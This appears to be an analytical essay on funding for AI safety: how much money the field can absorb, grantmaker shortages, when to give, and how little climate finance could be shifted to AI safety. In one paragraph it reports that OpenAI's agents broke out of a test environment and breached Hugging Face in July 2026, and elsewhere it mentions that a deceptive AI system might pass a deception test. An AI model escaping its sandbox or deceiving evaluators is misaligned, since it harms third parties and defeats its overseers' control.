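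The third step is very optimistic. It assumes that the founders would give AI safety $3.7 billion a year, or 4.7% of their pledged wealth. If they gave away 10% of that wealth each year, nearly half of their giving would go to AI safety, compared with 14% of the OpenAI Foundation's. If the founders also put 14% of their giving into AI safety, the target would fall from $6.84 billion to $4.3 billion.

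However, the model's main result leaves out Anthropic's employees, and the model estimates their pool at only $10.9 billion. The pledges and matching gifts are worth about six times that at the offer price, and employees can start giving before 2028.

### The early years already look wrong

Funders report giving about $500 million in 2025, more than twice the model's starting figure. Their plans for 2026 total about $1.5 billion, which exceeds the model's estimate of what the field can use in 2028, $0.92 billion. The model's figure for 2027 is lower still, at $0.41 billion, although it may leave out existing funders.

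Funders could miss their plans for 2026. TNW reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion to all causes this year, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That would leave roughly $1 billion for everything else, so Coefficient may have trouble giving the more than $1 billion it planned for AI alone. But documented grants to the field had already reached $530 million.

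Part of the mismatch comes from Chuzeville's stricter definition of AI safety. If work meeting that definition received the same share of the money in 2026 as the model implies for 2025, it would get about $0.68 billion, which is still three-quarters of the capacity Chuzeville expects two years later.

A higher starting capacity changes the result a lot. If the field can use $1.5 billion in 2026 and its capacity grows by 50% a year, it could use $3.4 billion in 2028 and $7.6 billion in 2030, so it would reach the $6.84 billion target three years earlier than in the model. The backlog would be about $5 billion instead of $20 billion, or $9 billion if existing funders kept giving $1.5 billion a year on top.

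This calculation assumes that the field is using its money well now. Large commitments show that funders can find organisations to accept the money, but it will take years to find out what those organisations achieve.

### Who would choose the projects and run them?

By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people work as AI safety grantmakers, finding and assessing projects for funders. In 2025, three investigators on Coefficient's technical AI safety team handled $140 million, or about $47 million each. If their average grant was $1 million, each of them approved almost one a week, while also rejecting other proposals and checking on earlier grants.

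If each investigator handles $47 million a year, granting an extra $6.84 billion a year would require about 150 more investigators. That is a small number of people, but they need enough technical knowledge to judge research and enough independence to turn down friends. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient thinks a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He says that when a good candidate turns down the job, the money often goes unspent for another year.

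Funders can get around this by making larger grants. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution was more than those three investigators handled in all of 2025. But an organisation that receives that much needs experienced managers, who are also scarce. Most AI safety fellowships train researchers, while few programmes prepare people to run operations, recruit staff or raise money. One of the first such programmes, the Generator Residency, planned to take only 15 to 30 people in its first group.

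Senior researchers are also hard to hire. Many at AI companies earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. A nonprofit with enough money could match that, but the number of people with ten years' experience can't grow quickly. If each person cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year, $6.84 billion would pay for 23,000 to 34,000 people, around ten times as many as work in the field now. Higher salaries and large computing budgets would reduce that number, but the field would still have to grow enormously to spend the money.

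Even simpler charities need time to prepare. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households through mobile phones, but many recipients don't have phones, and Pollard reports that the charity raised investment this year to build a supply chain for them.

Some evidence suggests that AI safety spending can grow without becoming less effective. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, reported that his team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, while the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic and the whole field's spending had tripled, the marginal return would have fallen by two-thirds. Hazell also said that a shortage of grantmakers' time often held the team back, which suggests that good projects were still unfunded.

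This is weaker evidence than a measured result because the team was judging its own recent grants. The field also grew less than the team did. But the evidence fits the idea that AI safety had been short of people to approve projects rather than projects themselves.

### Could other kinds of spending absorb billions?

Some people think these limits apply mainly to research, and that donors could spend billions on things other industries already know how to do. The main suggestions are mass media, political campaigns, computing power and prizes.

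Media and politics can absorb the money. A blockbuster film costs $200–300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. By one count, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the political arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. A few million dollars could therefore greatly increase the safety side's presence in Washington.

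But it is easier to buy publicity than to change minds. A well-reviewed documentary about AI opened in 786 American cinemas in 2026 but sold only about 64,000 tickets. A campaign could also make AI safety look like one party's cause, which would make laws harder to pass when the other party is in power. And some of the new money can't be spent on politics, because Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving.

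Computing power is easy to buy in large amounts. A safety team that can test its methods only on small models might learn much more from large ones. Beyond a certain point, though, using more computing power requires more researchers to design the experiments.

Prizes would let donors fund research without choosing a team in advance. A donor could offer $1 billion for a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, and pay only if someone succeeded. But success would be difficult to recognise, because a deceptive system might pass the test. Small prizes for narrower problems would be easier to judge, but they wouldn't use billions of dollars.

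Reich suggests funding universities, which he thinks could absorb $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. This may suit AI safety, since most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences already come from outside the recognised field. Estimates based on AI safety organisations may therefore greatly understate how much money the field could use. But a university could relabel existing work as AI safety, and a donor would need good grantmakers to notice.

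### Give now, give later or pay for capacity?

If the new money arrives, giving early looks better. Suppose donors give $1.54 billion in 2026 and, with the model's $6.84 billion added, $8.38 billion in 2028. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar spent in 2026 does 5.4 times as much good as one spent in 2028. If returns fall as slowly as in Open Philanthropy's old model of GiveWell, the 2026 dollar does 1.9 times as much good. A donor who waited until 2028 and earned 7% a year would have only 14% more to give.

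The case for spending early is much weaker if little of the expected money arrives. If AI safety gets only a tenth of the model's new funding, a dollar spent early does 1.4 times as much good as a dollar spent later with logarithmic returns, and 1.15 times as much with the slower decline. With the slower decline, waiting and investing would be about as good.

If billions of dollars were already unspent because nobody had time to assess projects, another $1 million given to the same funds would achieve almost nothing until that backlog cleared.

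Berger advises donors who have cash now to spend it faster, partly to fill good funding gaps before larger donors do. *we need unhobbled donors* makes a similar argument and urges smaller donors to start projects that the largest funders won't support. Its author works in AI safety and might benefit from such giving, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

An earlier formal model, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also supported spending more now. One critic was puzzled that its best plans put the heaviest spending after the most likely arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Such timing can make sense if the field is growing fast and the date is very uncertain, but the answer depends heavily on the forecast.

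Donors have good reasons to keep some money back. Future AI systems may reveal dangers that nobody is working on yet, and a donor who has spent everything can't fund work on them. Organisations that grow quickly on early gifts may also need help if the large donors don't appear.

Early money may be best spent on programmes that bring more people into the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient's staff, argues that many people who join large safety organisations would do more good by starting such programmes. The argument relies partly on surveys in which people working on AI safety said these programmes had influenced them. The surveys probably exaggerate the effect, because they leave out participants who went on to do something else, and because some of those who entered the field would have done so anyway.

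Suppose a $500,000 programme produces one extra grantmaker, who grants $30 million that would otherwise have waited a year. If a year's delay makes those grants 10% less valuable, the programme has gained the equivalent of $3 million in its first year alone. But this gain depends on producing someone who wouldn't otherwise have done the job. Paying the salary of a grantmaker at Coefficient would add little, since Coefficient can already afford more staff than it can find.

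Donors whose wealth doesn't come from AI could also protect the field's independence. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. TNW warns that such scrutiny will increasingly depend on the share prices of the companies under investigation. If those prices collapsed, donors with AI wealth would have less to give, but other donors could keep the investigators working.

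## Could climate money be moved to AI safety?

Probably less than 1% of climate finance could be moved to AI safety within a few years. Even that would be several times what donors plan to give to AI safety in 2026. But no large climate funder seems to have moved money from climate to AI safety, and those that have cut climate spending have mostly used the money for something else.

### Who controls the money

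Households, banks and companies, including state-owned ones, supplied $1,561 billion in 2024, or 78% of the total climate spending that Abraham and colleagues report. A family that buys an electric car needs a car anyway. If it decided that AI safety mattered more than the climate, buying a petrol car instead would free only $5,000 of the $35,000 in the earlier example. A bank that turns down a wind farm lends to someone else who can repay the loan, and most AI safety research earns no money to repay one. A utility needs power plants whatever its managers think about AI.

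Development banks and climate funds supplied another $283 billion. The governments that own or fund them decide what the money is for. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, the World Bank dropped its overall target of putting 45% of its financing into projects with climate benefits, according to the environmental group NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). Separate targets remain for the bank's main lending arms, and more than 100 developing countries had asked it to keep its climate plan. If the bank dropped those targets too, it would still have to lend for development, so the money might go to roads or gas plants, but it wouldn't fund research on controlling AI.

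Governments spent $140 billion directly. They can change their budgets, but they have already promised much of this money to construction projects, subsidy schemes or other countries.

Foundations have more freedom, but a founder may have left instructions to protect nature, trustees have to approve new programmes, and many grants run for several years. A charity that accepts a gift for protecting forests generally can't spend it on AI. Foundations find it hard to move money even within climate work. In 2024, more than 70% of their climate grants for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. Menon and Dooley say funders have known about this imbalance for some time, but it grew that year. They blame restrictions set by boards, a lack of staff who can vet groups in unfamiliar places, and doubts about how much money those groups could use. A climate foundation that wanted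 to fund AI safety would face the same obstacles, and its staff would also have to learn a new subject.

Individual donors can move their money most easily. Someone who gives $100 a month to a climate charity can switch it to AI safety at any time. But many people give because they love a particular landscape or because a friend asked them to, and they may have no interest in comparing causes.

### How much could move?

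Nobody has measured how much of this money could be redirected, so the percentages below are assumptions. They describe what each group could redirect each year by about 2029 if it wanted to, which is much more than it is likely to redirect.

| Who controls the money | Amount in 2024 | Share that could move | Amount that could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households, banks and companies | $1,561 billion | 0% | 0 |
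| Development banks and climate funds | $283 billion | 0% | 0 |
| Governments | $140 billion | 5% | $7 billion |
| Foundations | $6.9 billion | 25% | $1.7 billion |
| Individual donors | $5.7–12.4 billion | 50% | $2.9–6.2 billion |
| **Total** | **about $2 trillion** | **about 0.6–0.7%** | **$12–15 billion** |

The 5% for governments is a guess at the share of their climate money that they haven't yet committed. Most of the foundations' current grants will have ended by 2029, but the figure for foundations is only 25% because three-quarters of the money is assumed to belong to foundations or programmes that exist to protect the environment. The 50% for individuals is based on the assumption that half of their giving comes from people who would never consider another cause.

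The government row accounts for about half of the total and is the least certain. The other rows add up to $4.6–7.9 billion a year that donors could move. That is 0.2–0.4% of climate finance, but three to five times the $1.5 billion that AI safety funders plan to give in 2026. The size of charitable giving is therefore a much better guide than the $2 trillion to how much money AI safety could gain from climate work.

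### Where does the money go when governments cut?

Recent cuts to foreign aid give some idea of what happens when governments spend less on one cause. Aid fell by 23% in 2025, a cut of tens of billions of dollars, and NRDC attributes 70% of the fall to the United States. Governments spend about $150 million a year on AI safety, so even if all of that had come from the aid cuts, it would account for less than 1% of the money cut.

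The UK should be the most promising case, because it spends an unusually large amount on its AI Security Institute. In May 2026 the UK told the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, that it would halve a £1.6 billion pledge from 2023. The £800 million saving is about 12 times the institute's budget for 2025/26. Since 2025 the Treasury has promised the institute an extra £120 million, but even if all of it came from the climate cut, the other £680 million went elsewhere.

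The UK's cut also did more damage than its size suggests. The UK had signed an agreement for the money, so the cut disrupted the fund's budget. The United States had earlier cancelled its remaining pledges to the fund, but the fund wasn't counting on that money because the US had never signed agreements for the full amount.

Many governments have tried to protect climate finance while shrinking their aid budgets, so more of the cuts fall on health and other programmes. Bill Gates objected to this kind of trade-off in an October 2025 memo.

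### Bill Gates's memo

In *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates (2025) argued that climate change is serious but won't end civilisation, and that the world should deal with climate change, disease and poverty in proportion to the suffering each causes. He thought some climate aid would do more good if governments spent it on health and farming. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, was going to have 25% less money over the next five years than over the previous five.

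Worland (2025) reported in *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo* that scientists objected to the memo and President Trump cheered it. Gates told journalists that he would accept an extra 0.1°C of warming to get rid of malaria. But he also wanted more investment in clean technologies, such as low-carbon cement and jet fuel, that still cost more than the fossil fuel versions. In the memo, he describes AI as a tool that speeds up this kind of innovation.

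Gates had made his largest cuts to climate advocacy before the memo came out. Early in 2025, his organisation Breakthrough Energy reduced its grants, then closed its policy office and laid off more than three dozen people in the United States and Europe. Gelles (2025) reported that Gates made the cuts because he didn't expect the American policy team to have much influence while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House.

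In February 2026, Breakthrough's Catalyst fund, which helps companies build their first large plants, stopped making new investments, according to Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026). The fund had raised more than $1 billion and backed ten start-ups.

The Gates Foundation, which is separate from Breakthrough, then committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). These tools may save lives, but they make AI more widely used, so the money is closer to capabilities spending than to AI safety spending. There is also no sign that the money came from Gates's climate work.

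Breakthrough's retreat also affected support for nuclear power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which few other environmental nonprofits backed, according to Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended*. Breakthrough had also helped to pass America's clean-energy tax credits in 2022, and it closed its policy office just as Republicans were preparing to repeal some of them. Founders Pledge favours this kind of advocacy, so the field may lose some of its most valuable spending when a donor like Gates leaves, even though total climate finance barely changes.

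### Foundations that fund both

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, comes closest to having replaced climate work with AI work. Its climate programme ends in 2026, and it launched AI Opportunity in 2025, according to its *New Work*. But the foundation had chosen the end date years earlier, as its *Changing With the World Around Us* explains, and its programmes on nuclear risks, Nigeria and criminal justice also had planned end dates. AI Opportunity is mainly about jobs and the economy rather than safety.

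MacArthur gave climate groups several years' notice and has made some closing grants, including more than $6 million for climate journalism. Its grantees therefore have time to look for other donors, unlike the groups that relied on Breakthrough.

MacArthur is also one of the ten members of Humanity AI, the $500 million coalition mentioned earlier. Another member, the Packard Foundation, is a major climate funder whose president is taking over as chair of ClimateWorks' board. So foundations can fund both subjects, but even the coalition's "security" priority covers things like driverless cars and automated lending decisions, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The coalition's early grants were also small, with $8 million going to its first twelve grantees, according to *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call*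 (Almeida, 2026).

The Hewlett Foundation, another climate funder, has gone a little further with a $3.4 million grant to study AI and biosecurity. The grant is in addition to its climate work and far too small to replace it.

Not all large donors are leaving climate work. SEJ's *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that many well-known philanthropists were backing away from climate giving, but Michael Bloomberg had just announced $590 million in environmental commitments. About $285 million of that was for the shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy.

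### What would moving 1% do?

Suppose climate donors moved 1% of their mitigation giving to AI safety. Based on ClimateWorks' range for 2024, that would be about $120–180 million a year. Its importance depends on what it is compared with:

| Compared with | Size of the comparison | $120–180 million as a share or multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety giving in 2025 | $500 million | 24–36% |
| AI safety giving planned for 2026 | $1.5 billion | 8–12% |
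| Foundations' grants for clean electricity, 2024 | $840 million | 14–21% |
| Foundations' grants for adaptation, 2024 | $870 million | 14–21% |
| Foundations' grants for food and farming in Africa, 2024 | nearly $80 million | at least 1.5–2.3 times |
| Grants in Giving Green's latest announcement | $40.5 million | 3–4.4 times |

(The last figure comes from Giving Green's *Top Climate Nonprofits & Giving Strategies for 2026 and Beyond* (2026).)

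The transfer would have raised giving to AI safety by at least half in 2024. By 2026 it would be a useful but modest increase.

The effect on climate groups would depend on how donors made the cut. If every group lost 1% of its income, most would hardly notice. If one foundation closed a programme, a charity with a $2 million budget might lose a $500,000 grant and have to lay off a quarter of its staff. If the whole cut fell on work in Africa, it could eliminate all foundation funding for food and farming there.

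By the earlier formula, if the two causes are equally important and tractable, a dollar moved from climate to AI safety in 2026 would do 8–13 times as much good if returns are logarithmic. If returns decline more slowly, at the rate Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell, it would do 2.2–2.6 times as much. Both results assume average projects on both sides, so a donor who gave up an excellent climate project to fund a mediocre AI project could still do harm overall.

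### Do the two causes have to compete?

Many people object that this is a false choice. A reply to Gates in Worth agreed that money is short but argued that the debate should go beyond dividing up existing funds. AI safety donors could look for money almost anywhere else, since climate mitigation receives at most about 2% of charitable giving. $120–180 million is about two hours of capital spending by the four big technology companies.

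Climate funders have had a similar argument among themselves. In a conversation published by the Packard Foundation, ClimateWorks' president, Helen Mountford, recalls that funders used to worry that adaptation would take money from mitigation. She now thinks the two can add to each other, because adaptation attracts donors who care about farming, food or health. Consistent with this, Holder reports in *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m* that foundation giving for adaptation more than doubled in three years, while giving for mitigation also grew. But some of the adaptation money is older spending under a new name, and giving for mitigation might have grown even faster without the adaptation funding.

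AI safety and climate work have less in common than climate adaptation and mitigation do, so they are less likely to share donors. People who made fortunes in technology have funded most of AI safety's recent growth, and early signs suggest that climate giving held steady or rose in 2025. Neither field therefore seems to have drawn much money away from the other so far.

Causes compete more directly inside a fixed budget. A minister with £100 million left to allocate can't give all of it to both a climate fund and an AI institute. Gates told Worland and other journalists that causes compete for money in national budgets, even if they shouldn't, and that trying to persuade rich countries to be more generous was "a pretty lonely cause".

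Another objection is that publicly calling for climate money to move could harm AI safety more than it helps. *How to Measure Climate Progress* compares Gates's essay to a Rorschach test, because anyone can quote the parts that suit them. Gates had called climate change a very important problem, but many people read the essay as a retreat. People could read an AI safety group's appeal for climate money just as selectively, and the group might later need climate campaigners' support, for example on rules for data centres. Since so little climate money can move, such a campaign would risk a lot of goodwill for a small sum. Asking technology companies or new donors for the money carries much less of this risk.

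Despite both objections, an individual donor still has to choose between the two causes. Someone with $1,000 to give can split it, but each dollar can go to only one cause. Governments could afford both, but the donor doesn't control what governments do. Choosing privately also doesn't damage goodwill.

The same is true of careers. Climate groups employ many experienced managers and grantmakers, who are scarce in AI safety and may be needed there more than money. A grantmaker who left a climate foundation could be worth far more to AI safety than a donation equal to their salary. But the foundation would lose that person's judgement, and if good grantmakers are also scarce in climate work, the move might do much less good overall than the difference in the two fields' budgets suggests.
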